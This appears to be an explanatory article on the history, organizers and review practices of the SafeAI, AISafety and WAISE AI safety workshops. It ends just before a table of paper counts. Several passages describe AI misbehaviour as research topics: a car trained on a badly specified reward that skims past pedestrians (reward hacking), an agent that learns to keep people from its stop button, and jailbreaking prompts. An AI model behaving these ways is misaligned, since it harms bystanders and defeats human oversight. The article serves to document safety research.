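# The SafeAI, AISafety and WAISE workshops and the people who organized them

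## The organizers and the two research traditions they came from

SafeAI, AISafety and WAISE are three series of academic workshops on the safety of artificial intelligence. WAISE, short for Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, first met in Västerås, Sweden, in September 2018. SafeAI followed in Honolulu in January 2019 and AISafety in Macao that August. The founding groups overlapped and drew on two fields, safety engineering and AI alignment. Safety engineering aims to show that a technical system, such as a train or an aircraft, will not cause unacceptable harm. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. WAISE reached its ninth edition in September 2026, while the latest known edition of SafeAI was in 2023 and that of AISafety in 2024.

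### The workshops and their host conferences

In computer science, a workshop is a small meeting of a day or two held at a larger conference. The conference supplies the venue and often a publisher, while the workshop's organizers choose the subject, find reviewers and invite speakers. The organizers must first persuade the conference to accept the workshop. For its 2026 edition, SafeComp, the host of WAISE, asked for a proposal of two to three pages on the workshop's goals, format, reviewing and length, with short biographies of the chairs and, for a returning series, an account of its earlier editions. Proposals were due in March for workshops in September. Under such rules, a series continues only if someone is willing to write each new proposal, which is one reason to look closely at who sat on the committees.

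The organizers of SafeAI and AISafety brought safety to AI researchers. SafeAI is held at the annual conference of AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which met for the 40th time in Singapore in January 2026. AISafety is held at IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Both conferences cover AI as a whole, so safety is one of dozens of subjects there. The WAISE organizers brought AI to safety engineers at SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. SAFECOMP is a narrower conference that dates from 1979, and its participants work on critical systems. Its other workshops in 2026 covered topics such as secure supply chains for industrial systems and assurance methods for critical systems.

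The organizing committee proposes a workshop, writes the call for papers and runs the event. The program committee reviews the submissions. Some series also have a steering committee of senior people who advise from year to year. Committee lists show who agreed to be named, but they are weaker evidence of who did the work.

### How each field defines a safety problem

Suppose a self-driving car has a pedestrian detector, a neural network that has learned from labelled photographs to find people in a camera image. A safety engineer starts with the hazard, the car hitting someone, and works back to its possible causes, one of which is a missed detection. The engineer sets a requirement, say no more than one miss in a million encounters under stated light and weather conditions, and collects evidence that the detector meets it. Checking a system against its specification is called verification,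 and checking that the specification meets the real need is called validation. The engineer then sets out the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

With conventional software, an engineer can read the code and trace each requirement to the lines that fulfil it. This isn't possible for the detector, because its behaviour comes from the photographs it was trained on. It may fail on a person in a wheelchair if few of those photographs showed wheelchairs. Relying on testing alone takes a lot of data. If the true miss rate is one in a million, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* independent encounters is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent only when *n* is about three million. The engineer therefore needs about three million encounters without a miss to support the requirement at 95 percent confidence, and even then the result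 holds only for roads that resemble those in the test.

The founders saw this difficulty as a reason to revise their own discipline. In the 2019 call for AISafety, the organizers described the technical foundations of traditional safety engineering as inadequate for learning systems that act in the physical world with growing autonomy. The organizers of the *1st International Workshop on Assuring AI-Enabled Distributed Systems in Safety-Critical Domains*, planned for SAFECOMP in 2026, still wrote that established methods often do not carry over directly.

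Now give the same car a perfect detector, and let it learn how to drive by trial and error from a reward, a number that training pushes as high as possible. Let the reward for a trip be

R = −t − 1000c,

where *t* is the duration in seconds and *c* the number of collisions. The designers wanted a car that is quick and safe. But a car that brushes past a pedestrian at a distance of twenty centimetres loses nothing under this formula, while a car that slows down loses a few seconds. Training will favour the close pass. The excellent detector makes matters worse, because a car that knows exactly where people are can cut the distance finer without touching them. Alignment researchers call the frightened pedestrians a negative side effect: harm to something that the stated objective leaves out. The broader fault, a high score earned in a way the designers did not want, is reward hacking. It is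 more than a textbook worry. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI counted it, with deception and sycophancy, among the faults of current AI systems.

The two failures arise at different points in building a system. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), in its research priorities for building trustworthy systems, separates specification and validation, which define a system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. Verification ought to catch the missed pedestrian. Only validation would expose the close pass, because the car does exactly what the formula rewards and could get through any amount of verification.

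This division is too neat in one respect, because safety engineers have always had to validate requirements, and an experienced one would probably ask about passing distance early. The fields differ more in the kind of system they consider. Safety engineers usually certify a product for a bounded use under conditions that can be written down, while much alignment research concerns systems whose uses and abilities nobody can list in advance. The AISafety organizers included both kinds of system in 2019 when they asked for work connecting present-day systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

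### Who organized and who steered

*WAISE 2018*, the call for the first WAISE that Faria (2018) forwarded to a system safety mailing list, named four organizers: Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute for digital systems; Orlando Avila-García of the technology company Atos; Rob Alexander of the University of York; and Andreas Theodorou, then at the University of Bath. Espinoza was the contact for questions. The steering committee was much more famous and consisted of Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the best-known advocates of alignment research; Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI; Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville; Raja Chatila of the Sorbonne; Nozha Boujemaa of the DATAIA Institute and the French computing institute INRIA; and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon.

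Four months later, Espinoza started SafeAI with four people who had not organized WAISE: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. All of them except Castillo-Effen also organized the first AISafety, with Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University, Freddy Lécué of the electronics company Thales, Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Chen, Mallah and John McDermid of York then joined SafeAI, whose *Organizing Committee* page for 2020 lists all three.

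| Series and year | Organizers | Steering committee |
|---|---|---|
| WAISE 2018 | Espinoza, Avila-García, Alexander, Theodorou | Russell, Chatila, Yampolskiy, Boujemaa, Nitzberg, Koopman |
| WAISE 2019 | Chihani, Gerasimou, Charpiat, Theodorou | Alexander, Dignum, Espinoza, Koopman, Russell, Chatila |
| WAISE 2020 | Avila-García, Castillo-Effen, Cheng, Chihani, Gerasimou | Alexander, Boujemaa, Dignum, Espinoza, Koopman, Russell, Chatila |
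| WAISE 2022 and 2024 | Gerasimou, Avila-García, Castillo-Effen, Cheng, Chihani | None listed |
| SafeAI 2019 | Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huang, Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen | None listed |
| SafeAI 2020 and 2021 | Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Chen, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huang, Castillo-Effen, Mallah, McDermid | None listed |
| SafeAI 2022 | Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo, Chen, Huang, Espinoza, Castillo-Effen, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Mallah, McDermid | None listed |
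| SafeAI 2023 | Pedroza, Huang, Chen, Theodorou | Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen, Mallah, McDermid |
| AISafety 2019 | Espinoza, Yu, Huang, Chen, Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lécué, Mallah | None listed |
| AISafety 2020* | Espinoza, McDermid, Huang, Castillo-Effen, Chen, Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Mallah | None listed |
| AISafety 2021 | Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Huang, Chen, Pedroza, Castillo-Effen, Ó hÉigeartaigh, McDermid, Mallah | None listed |
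| AISafety 2022* | Pedroza, Chen, Hernández-Orallo, Huang, Espinoza, Mallah, McDermid, Castillo-Effen | None listed |
| AISafety 2023 | Pedroza, Huang, Chen, Theodorou, Matragkas | Espinoza, Castillo-Effen, Hernández-Orallo, Mallah, McDermid |
| AISafety 2024 | Pedroza, Huang, Chen, Arnez | Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen, Mallah, McDermid, Theodorou |

\*For these two years, the names are those of the proceedings' editors, as listed in the computer science bibliography dblp under *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*. In other years, the editors and organizers were mostly the same people.

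Espinoza is the only person who organized the first edition of all three series. None of the other organizers of the first SafeAI or the first AISafety organized WAISE in 2018, and only Castillo-Effen did in the later years listed above. He joined in 2020, when Hernández-Orallo and Huang reviewed papers for WAISE. Theodorou moved in the opposite direction, from WAISE in 2018 and 2019 to SafeAI and AISafety in 2023.

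Zakaria Chihani of CEA LIST, Simos Gerasimou of York and Guillaume Charpiat of INRIA joined as organizers for the second edition of WAISE, while Espinoza and Alexander moved to the steering committee. Yampolskiy and Nitzberg had left that committee, and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University had joined it. By 2020 Chih-Hong Cheng, then at the car-parts maker DENSO, had brought the organizing team to five, and it hardly changed afterwards. The same people signed WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2022) and ran the workshop again in 2024. They worked for a defence company, research institutes and universities with a strong interest in verification and dependable software. None came from an institute devoted to long-term AI risk, and after 2018 Russell was the only prominent alignment researcher left among the advisers. The later calls list no steering committee.

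SafeAI and AISafety mixed the two traditions more from the start. Five of the six people who steered WAISE in 2018 later reviewed for SafeAI. The 47 reviewers for 2020 included Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and engineers at Renault, NVIDIA and the safety consultancy Adelard.

The lead in these two series passed from Espinoza to Gabriel Pedroza over about a year. Espinoza was still at CEA LIST, and still the first-named organizer, when *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) summarized the February 2021 meeting. By that summer's AISafety he had moved to a European Union funding body in Belgium, and Pedroza, of CEA LIST, had joined the committee. Pedroza was named first the following February in the opening slides, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues,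 2022). The dates suggest that Espinoza's job change prompted the succession, though no organizer gave that as the reason. The succession also kept the lead at CEA LIST. Every committee whose members' affiliations are known had at least one organizer from CEA, down to Nikolaos Matragkas at AISafety in 2023 and Fabio Arnez a year later.

In 2023 most of the founding group stepped back from organizing the workshops. Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen, Mallah and McDermid became the steering committee of SafeAI and, with Espinoza, of AISafety. Espinoza became a reviewer for SafeAI, according to its *Committees* page, which no longer lists Ó hÉigeartaigh in any role. Huang helped to organize all five editions of SafeAI and all six of AISafety, more than Espinoza did. Chen helped to organize all of these except the first SafeAI.

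This rotation altered the balance between the two traditions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mallah had been the organizers from institutions concerned with catastrophic risk. After 2022 one had left and the other had an advisory seat, so the people who wrote the proposals and ran the sessions came from engineering, formal verification and academic AI. Alignment stayed on the program. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* that Russell and Nitzberg took part in a panel on AGI and alignment at the 2023 meeting. But from then on the catastrophic-risk tradition depended on guests, advisers and submitted papers.

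### What the organizers brought with them

Espinoza was mainly a convener, and the 2021 SafeAI summary, on which he is first author, is typical of that work. Its eight authors declare an interest in AI and safety engineering as a single subject that includes law and ethics. His new employer was called ECSEL, then KDT, and finally the Chips Joint Undertaking. The European Union's *Chips Joint Undertaking* page describes it as a partnership of the EU, participating states and industry associations that promotes advanced chip technology in Europe. He was still there in November 2025, when colleagues circulated plans for its stand at the trade fair *SEMICON Europa 2025*.

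McDermid and Castillo-Effen represented established practice in safety-critical systems. York, where McDermid works, supplied people to all three series, including Alexander and Gerasimou at WAISE. A SafeAI 2023 paper by Chiara Picardi, Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and Ibrahim Habli, on transferring assurance for machine learning in autonomous systems, illustrates the York approach by applying the field's assurance methods to learned components. Castillo-Effen belongs to Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories and brought the view of a company that has to get demanding customers to accept its systems. His longest commitment was to WAISE, which he was still organizing in 2024. That year's AISafety committee list still has McDermid at York and Castillo-Effen at Lockheed Martin.

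Pedroza's research also belongs on the assurance side. He, the WAISE organizer Chihani and six others wrote a SafeAI 2023 paper on assessing the trustworthiness of AI by aggregating several criteria. Any certifier faces this problem when a system scores well on accuracy but badly on robustness. By the summer of 2023 Pedroza had left CEA LIST for Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software, and he was there when he led AISafety in 2024.

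Huang comes closest to working in both fields. He is a professor at the University of Liverpool, whose *Xiaowei Huang* page lists his expertise as verification, explainable AI, and AI safety and security. He heads AI in his school and founded a laboratory on autonomous systems. On another University of Liverpool page, he says the laboratory's mission is for every AI system in a safety-critical setting to come with a certification guarantee, a goal a safety engineer might set for aircraft software. His textbook *Machine Learning Safety*, written with Gaojie Jin and Wenjie Ruan, came out in December 2022, according to the Trustworthy ACPS Lab's *News*. Two months earlier, the lab had published a paper on reliability assessment and safety arguments for machine learning components, which generalizes the assurance case for the pedestrian detector.

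Hernández-Orallo came from research on measuring intelligence. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) treats the evaluation of natural and artificial intelligence together, and the SafeAI organizers' recurring question of how capability and generality affect safety fits his research closely. He makes the connection to long-term risk himself in an answer on the Future of Life Institute's *José Hernández-Orallo* page, where he argues that people need to know what new kinds of intelligence can do, and what their behaviour means, before they can use the power of AI responsibly. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *José Hernández-Orallo* profile lists him as a director of research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a professor on partial leave in Valencia, and his home page, *José Hernández-Orallo*, listed the same two posts in July 2026.

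Ó hÉigeartaigh trained in genome evolution. He was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a program on the global risks and governance of advanced AI, according to CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* page. He works mainly on governance, including cooperation with researchers in China, but has also taken part in technical work. At SafeAI 2021, he, John Burden and Hernández-Orallo presented experiments on negative side effects in SafeLife, a simulated world built for studying them. In a more recent position paper, on his PhilPeople page, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hernández-Orallo and a dozen others criticize evaluators for treating an AI system as fixed and assessable once, at release, although it may go on learning in use. A similar objection applies to safety engineering, since an assurance case written for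 one version of a learned component may not hold for the next.

Mallah's background is unusual among the organizers. He ran enterprise risk management systems at the asset manager BlackRock during the financial crisis, where he came to appreciate how rare, extreme risks interact with technology, according to the *Our team* page of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). He joined the Future of Life Institute in 2014. His characteristic work there, surveying and synthesizing the field of AI safety, led to his appointment in 2021 as executive director of the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety, a body set up to build a shared knowledge base. The institute's *Richard Mallah* page also lists him as a co-chair of SafeAI and AISafety, a more senior title than the committee lists gave anyone. He has since founded CARMA and was its executive director in April 2025, according to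 SCAI's *Richard MALLAH* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site. He still works part-time at the Future of Life Institute.

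## WAISE: bringing AI to a safety engineering conference

*Call for Papers* (Alexander, 2018) invited system safety specialists to the first WAISE. Engineers were beginning to design AI systems that work near people or with them. According to the organizers, existing safety engineering and legal mechanisms needed revision for such systems, so that nobody comes to harm and the benefits outweigh the unintended consequences.

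The organizers pointed to two changes. People were dropping out of the control loop, in which a system senses its surroundings, decides and acts, and the software in that loop was getting its behaviour from machine learning instead of from engineers who modelled and programmed it. A human supervisor can catch an opaque system's errors, and engineers can inspect an autonomous system before release if its code is readable, but a system that is both autonomous and opaque has neither protection. The organizers had cars, care robots and collaborative industrial robots in mind.

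They placed approaches to AI safety on a spectrum from pure theory (moral philosophy or ethics) to pure engineering practice, and wanted to combine the two ends. Alignment fits badly on that spectrum. Reward hacking, for instance, is a technical fault in machine learning that neither an ethicist nor a certifier would ordinarily fix.

The list of 29 topics was more useful than the scheme. Safety engineers could write about continuous verification and validation, monitoring of a running system, standards and certification, or experience from industry. Alignment researchers could choose negative side effects, reward hacking, the alignment of values and goals, or scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check. The list also included liability, weapons and the trolley problem. Some topics belonged to both fields, especially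 distribution shift, in which a learned system receives inputs unlike its training data.

Three of the four WAISE organizers were new in 2019. Their call dropped several of the previous year's topics: value alignment, goal alignment, scalable oversight, weaponization, the trolley problem, and the loss of values through later training. They added one topic, the trade-off in learning systems between trying something new and repeating what has worked. Standards and certification moved from 25th on the list to first, while negative side effects moved from first to eighth. The order may mean little, but most of the dropped topics concerned alignment and ethics.

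### From submission to the Springer volume

An author could send the first WAISE a full paper of up to 12 pages, a position paper of up to five, or a short abstract proposing a talk. At least three members of the program committee reviewed each paper. In 2019 the reviewers could see the authors' names unless the authors chose to remove them. In 2018 submissions closed on 22 May, decisions were due 13 days later, on 4 June, and final versions were due on 18 June. That left enough time for three reviews before the decision, but not for a round of revision and a second review.

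The three-reviewer rule came from the publisher. Erwin Schoitsch, who chaired the workshops, explained in SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) that the workshops had to meet Springer's guidelines once they had their own volumes in *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, a series of conference books. Their selection criteria differed from the main conference's because they encouraged unfinished work and potentially controversial topics. In 2018 the five workshops together accepted 49 of 73 papers (67 percent), while the main conference accepted 20 of 63 (32 percent).

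WAISE ran for one day in Västerås, from 8:30 to 18:00. It opened with Koopman's keynote on the safety of autonomous vehicles and ended with a best paper award. Authors presented 17 papers in six sessions, on subjects from uncertainty in automated driving to ethical design. Each session included a debate with appointed discussants, a format the organizers also used at AAAI and IJCAI. A session of three papers had only an hour for both the talks and the debate.

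Both editions of the book came out before the workshop met, so the authors could not include anything they learned from those debates. According to the publisher's page for Gallina, Skavhaug and colleagues' *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (2018), the paperback appeared on 21 August and the electronic edition on 3 September.

Still, a WAISE author gets three reviews and a paper with page numbers in a series that libraries buy and bibliographies index, whereas an informal workshop may offer an audience, some comments and a link on a web page. This matters to researchers whose employers count publications, and perhaps most to those writing between two fields, whose papers might look too applied to a machine learning conference and too speculative to a safety journal.

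Publishing in the proceedings has drawbacks. The 2019 organizers refused papers under simultaneous submission elsewhere. SASSUR, a sister workshop on system assurance, includes a paper in the proceedings only if at least one author registers and presents it, which means paying a fee and usually traveling. Many readers also have to pay, and the publisher's page for the 2018 volume lists only one chapter as open access. For 2026, the SafeComp organizers again offered to publish full workshop papers of 6 to 12 pages after at least three independent reviews.

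### "Boxing Clever" and the training data

The open-access chapter is "Boxing Clever" by Rob Ashmore and Matthew Hill, the first paper of the first session. Their starting point was that training data encodes requirements. If nobody has written down that a pedestrian detector must recognize people in wheelchairs, the detector can learn this only from the training photographs. An assurance case for a learned component therefore has to cover the data, and Ashmore and Hill looked for ways to examine it without special hardware.

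The input is a table of numbers in which each row is a sample and each column a feature, such as one measurement of a flower. Ashmore and Hill rescale every feature so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. All the samples then lie in a unit cube with one dimension per feature. The rest of the method uses boxes inside this cube, each with a lower and an upper limit for every feature. Checking whether a sample with *d* features lies in a given box takes very little computation, at most 2*d* comparisons.

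The first calculation shows how evenly the samples cover the cube. If *n* samples were spread evenly, a box with sides of length *l* would hold *x* of them on average when

*l* = (*x*/*n*)^(1/*d*).

Ashmore and Hill place a box around each sample and count the samples inside. They calculate the box's size from the number of samples it ought to hold. With 10,000 samples and two features, for example, a box that ought to hold ten samples has sides of about 0.03. To compare crowded regions with sparse ones, they take the ratio of the 99th percentile of the counts to the 1st. In their experience, a ratio below 100 is reasonable and one above 1,000 may need special justification. A sample alone in its box is worth showing to a subject expert, since it may be a recording error or a rare case. They tried this on Pen Digits, a dataset of handwritten digits stored as pen positions. The sample from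 the sparsest region might have been a 6 or perhaps an 8, and the one from the densest region was an ordinary 2.

The algorithm then looks for holes. It starts at a random point and grows a box until samples block it on every side, then repeats this from other points and keeps the largest box. In Iris, a classic set of flower measurements, the largest hole took up more than a quarter of the cube. No flower combined a high value of the third feature with a low value of the fourth. The engineer then has to ask a botanist whether such flowers exist. If they do, the model may encounter one in use without having been trained on anything like it.

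A variation finds regions that belong to a single class. It removes all the 5s from Pen Digits, grows an empty box around the place where one of them was, and puts the 5s back, so that the box contains only 5s. One such box held over 34 percent of all the 5s, and another held over 57 percent of the 6s, though each filled less than half a percent of the cube. Randomly generated tests would hardly ever land there, but a model that often gives an answer other than 5 inside the box of 5s has a problem that an engineer would want to know about.

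For distribution shift, Ashmore and Hill treat any new input that falls outside the cube, or well inside a hole, as a possible warning. They also test whole batches. They draw nested boxes around roughly 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the training data and count how many new inputs land in each layer. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive. Without a shift, about 200 should fall in the innermost box, 200 in each of the three layers around it and 200 outside. If the counts are instead 120, 160, 200, 240 and 280, the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences divided by the expected count, is

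χ² = (80² + 40² + 0² + 40² + 80²)/200 = 80.

When the training set is large, chance pushes this figure above 9.5 only 5 percent of the time, so a higher figure lets the engineer be confident that the inputs have drifted outwards. It does not show whether the model's answers have become worse. In Ashmore and Hill's trials, random selections from the training data did not routinely trigger the test, but inputs with each feature value chosen separately did. These trials were extremely simple, as they acknowledged, because real drift is usually subtler than scrambled data.

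The method works less well as the number of features grows. With 10,000 samples and ten features, the box that should hold ten samples spans half the range of every feature. With 1,000 features it spans more than 99 percent, so being in the same box no longer means that two samples are close. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. The boxes also treat features as unconnected, whereas a pixel means little without its neighbours. Ashmore and Hill acknowledged both limits and suggested compressing images to fewer dimensions first, but left that for future work. So in 2018 the method could not have checked the photographs used to train a pedestrian detector.

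Engineers are still working on the problem. SAFECOMP's 2026 *Conference Scientific Program* lists a paper by Thomas Stefani and colleagues on moving from high-dimensional spaces to verifiable coverage of a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work.

### Human values in the same proceedings

The first proceedings also contain work on AI alignment. One of the 17 WAISE papers listed in dblp's *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018* (2018), by Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron, is about reproducibility and the neuropsychology of human values. Designing an AI system to respect human values requires an account of what those values are. Part of that account comes from psychology and neuroscience, and findings that other laboratories cannot reproduce are a poor basis for the design.

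This concern barely overlaps with Ashmore and Hill's. Their boxes would not flag the car that brushes past pedestrians, since its inputs may match its training data perfectly, and better research on values will not help an engineer whose detector was trained on data without wheelchairs. The 2018 organizers were right that a safe car needs both kinds of work, though publishing the two papers in one book does not combine that work.

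The only other title in the 2018 list that is as plainly about alignment belongs to a paper by Vahid Behzadan, Arslan Munir and Roman Yampolskiy on a psychopathological approach to safety engineering in AI and AGI. Yampolskiy was then on the steering committee, which suggests that some of the alignment content came through the organizers' own contacts. In another paper, a team led by Alexandre Moreira Nascimento wrote about the division itself and how differences between the mindsets of AI and system safety affect autonomous vehicles.

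### Nine editions and the arrival of language models

WAISE has met every year since 2018. The table lists its earliest and most recent editions, with the number of WAISE papers and the totals for all SAFECOMP workshops where known.

| Edition | Place and date | WAISE papers | Papers accepted by all workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Västerås, 18 September 2018 | 17 | 49 of 73 |
| 2nd | Turku, 10 September 2019 | – | – |
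| 7th | Florence, 17 September 2024 | – | 36 of 64 |
| 8th | Stockholm, 9 September 2025 | 9 | 43 of 61 |
| 9th | Valencia, 22 September 2026 | – | – |

The total for 2024 comes from Ceccarelli, Trapp and colleagues' *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops* (2024), and the 2025 figures from Törngren, Gallina and colleagues' *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* (2025). WAISE supplied over a third of the workshop papers in its first year and about a fifth in 2025. Two years are too few to show a trend, but one likely reason for the smaller share is that AI papers no longer need a dedicated workshop to get into SAFECOMP. The 2025 volume includes AI papers from several other workshops, and 2026 added two new workshops alongside WAISE, one on over-reliance on AI in safety-critical work and one on dependable AI in embedded systems. The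 audience remains small and practical, with 198 people at the conference and its workshops, half of them from industry (SAFECOMP, 2025).

Language models first appear in WAISE's aims as a tool. By 2024 the organizers had added a theme to their call for papers on using generative AI and large language models to engineer safety-critical systems. Two of the nine papers in 2025 fit this theme. One is about generative AI for fault tree analysis, in which an engineer works back from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. The other uses generative AI and simulated copies of vehicles to find vehicle control features that become unsafe when combined.

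A third paper from 2025 treats the language model itself as the hazard. It is about an efficient way to retrofit models against jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. This is the closest the 2025 edition came to alignment, and no title that year mentions human values or AGI. The other six papers would have suited the 2018 call. They deal with testing, robots working beside people, outliers, missing medical data, single-pixel defects in images, and control in the presence of an adversary.

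By 2026, work at SAFECOMP, the conference that hosts WAISE, had extended to general-purpose AI and language models. Michael Kläs, who presented a classification of uncertainty in machine learning at the first WAISE, returned to SAFECOMP with a position paper on measuring uncertainty in content generated by general-purpose AI. Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote a 2018 WAISE paper on what counts as acceptably safe for reinforcement learning, also co-wrote a paper on the functional safety of language models in cars, listed in SAFECOMP's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program*. Other speakers at the main conference discussed hidden hazardous failures in systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) and the assurance of a language model that extracts information from clinical reports.

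AI agents, in the current sense of language models that carry out long tasks by operating software, have received less attention. No WAISE title from 2025 mentions them, nor does any title in the main conference's 2026 program.

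## SafeAI and AISafety: how papers were chosen and debated

The call for the first SafeAI invited papers on 18 topics. Safety engineers would have recognized verification, runtime monitoring (checking a system's behaviour while it operates) and certification (an authority's formal approval of a system). The call also included reward hacking and corrigibility (the property of an AI system that leaves people able to correct it or switch it off), which would have been familiar to alignment researchers. It also listed scalable oversight and the loss of values through later training, two topics that the WAISE organizers dropped in 2019.

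Some entries joined the two vocabularies. "Human-in-the-loop and the scalable oversight problem", for example, pairs the old engineering practice of having a person supervise the machine with a problem from alignment research.

Whether an emergency stop works can depend on both its hardware and how the machine was trained. An engineer has to show that a factory robot's stop button works. But an agent trained by reward earns nothing while it is stopped, so training can favour actions that keep people away from the button. The button could then pass every electrical test and still be useless. A paper by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, listed in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, proposes addressing this "big red button" problem by moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it continues to collect reward.

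The organizers wanted to bridge short-term and long-term concerns, idealistic and pragmatic solutions, operations and policy, and industry and academia. Five years later, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the sixth AISafety, used nearly the same passage. The list of guiding questions had changed a little more, with a new question on how to safeguard generative AI and language models.

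### Review, debate and publication

Authors could submit a position paper of two to four pages, a technical paper of six to eight, or a one-page talk proposal to the first SafeAI. Two or three program committee members reviewed each paper. As at WAISE, reviewing was single-blind (reviewers saw the authors' names), though authors could remove their names. In its 2020 call, AISafety welcomed papers that the main IJCAI conference had rejected and let authors include the earlier reviews. Work that general AI reviewers might have found too applied or too odd could therefore be considered again.

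Both series divided their programs into thematic sessions, mostly of two to four papers. Presenters spoke for ten minutes per paper, or two minutes per poster. A discussant then critically reviewed the session's papers, and a chair led a debate on the individual papers and the questions they shared. The first session in SafeAI's 2021 program had an hour for three papers, which left about 30 minutes for the review and debate.

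Discussants were typically presenters from other sessions or members of the committee, according to the *SafeAI 2021* page on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on machines controlled by networked software. Talks were short, according to the same page, because the audience was interdisciplinary. Specialists therefore couldn't count on a critic from their own field, and a discussant from another field could raise questions that colleagues with the same assumptions probably wouldn't. In 2021, for example, Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks had a paper on the usefulness of test coverage measures for neural networks, while Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak had one on agents that can modify themselves. If Ashmore and Tětek had discussed each other's papers, Ashmore might have asked what evidence would ever justify releasing such an agent, and Tětek might have asked what a coverage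 figure is worth once the tested system has changed.

In their opening slides for 2020, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the organizers Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned that with so many perspectives in the room, any paper could probably be criticized harshly, because its authors had most likely missed something important. They asked for constructive discussion and added that the AI safety community had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be of any use. The slides also included a code for voting online on the best paper.

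The organizers published the papers on CEUR-WS, an online series of workshop proceedings that anyone can read for free, unlike most of the WAISE chapters in Springer's books. According to SafeAI's submissions page, authors keep the copyright and may leave their papers out of the volume, but nobody can remove a paper once it is published.

The debates left little record. The first AISafety volume, Espinoza, Yu and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, came out twelve days before the workshop opened, and the 2018 WAISE book also came out before its workshop. The 2023 volume came out more than seven weeks after the meeting, which left time for changes.

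### Editions and acceptance figures

| Edition | Place and date | Submissions | Full papers accepted | Other contributions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | Honolulu, 27 January 2019 | 33 | 12 | 10 short papers |
| SafeAI 2020 | New York, 7 February 2020 | 45 | 13 | 2 talks, 15 posters |
| SafeAI 2021 | Online, 8 February 2021 | 44 | 13 | 1 talk, 11 posters |
| SafeAI 2022 | Online, 28 February–1 March 2022 | 53 | 18 | 3 talks, 12 posters |
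| SafeAI 2023 | Washington, 13–14 February 2023 | 48 | 17 | 11 posters |
| AISafety 2019 | Macao, 11–12 August 2019 | – | – | – |
| AISafety 2020 | Online, January 2021 | – | – | – |
| AISafety 2021 | Online, 19–20 August 2021 | – | 11 | 7 posters |
| AISafety 2022 | Vienna, 24–25 July 2022 | – | – | – |
| AISafety 2023 | Macao, 21–22 August 2023 | – | – | – |
| AISafety 2024 | Jeju, 4 August 2024 | 11 | 8 | None |

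Most of the SafeAI figures come from the organizers' summaries. The 2019 summary is in Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues' *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (2019), the 2020 summary is in Bang, Barash and colleagues' *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program* (2020), and the 2022 summary is in AAAI's online magazine. The AISafety figures for 2021 come from counting the titles in dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021*. The 2020 edition of AISafety was part of a conference planned for Yokohama that met online the following January.

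SafeAI's reviewers accepted between 29 and 36 percent of submissions as full papers each year. (The organizers' summary for 2019 gives 39 percent, but 12 of 33 is 36 percent.) Between 57 and 67 percent of submissions got a place on the program when talks, short papers and posters are counted. AISafety accepted 73 percent in 2024, but that figure is a poor guide to how strict its reviewers were, because there were only 11 submissions and two different decisions would have changed it by 18 points.

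### The mix of papers

Counting titles gives a rough idea of whether the organizers got the kinds of papers they hoped for in their calls. The table below counts full papers and posters but not invited talks. A paper counts as alignment if its title concerns what an AI system pursues or the side effects of pursuing it, which includes rewards, preferences, obedience to law and agents that modify themselves. It counts as engineering if its title concerns whether a system works as specified, can be tested or assured, or copes with attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

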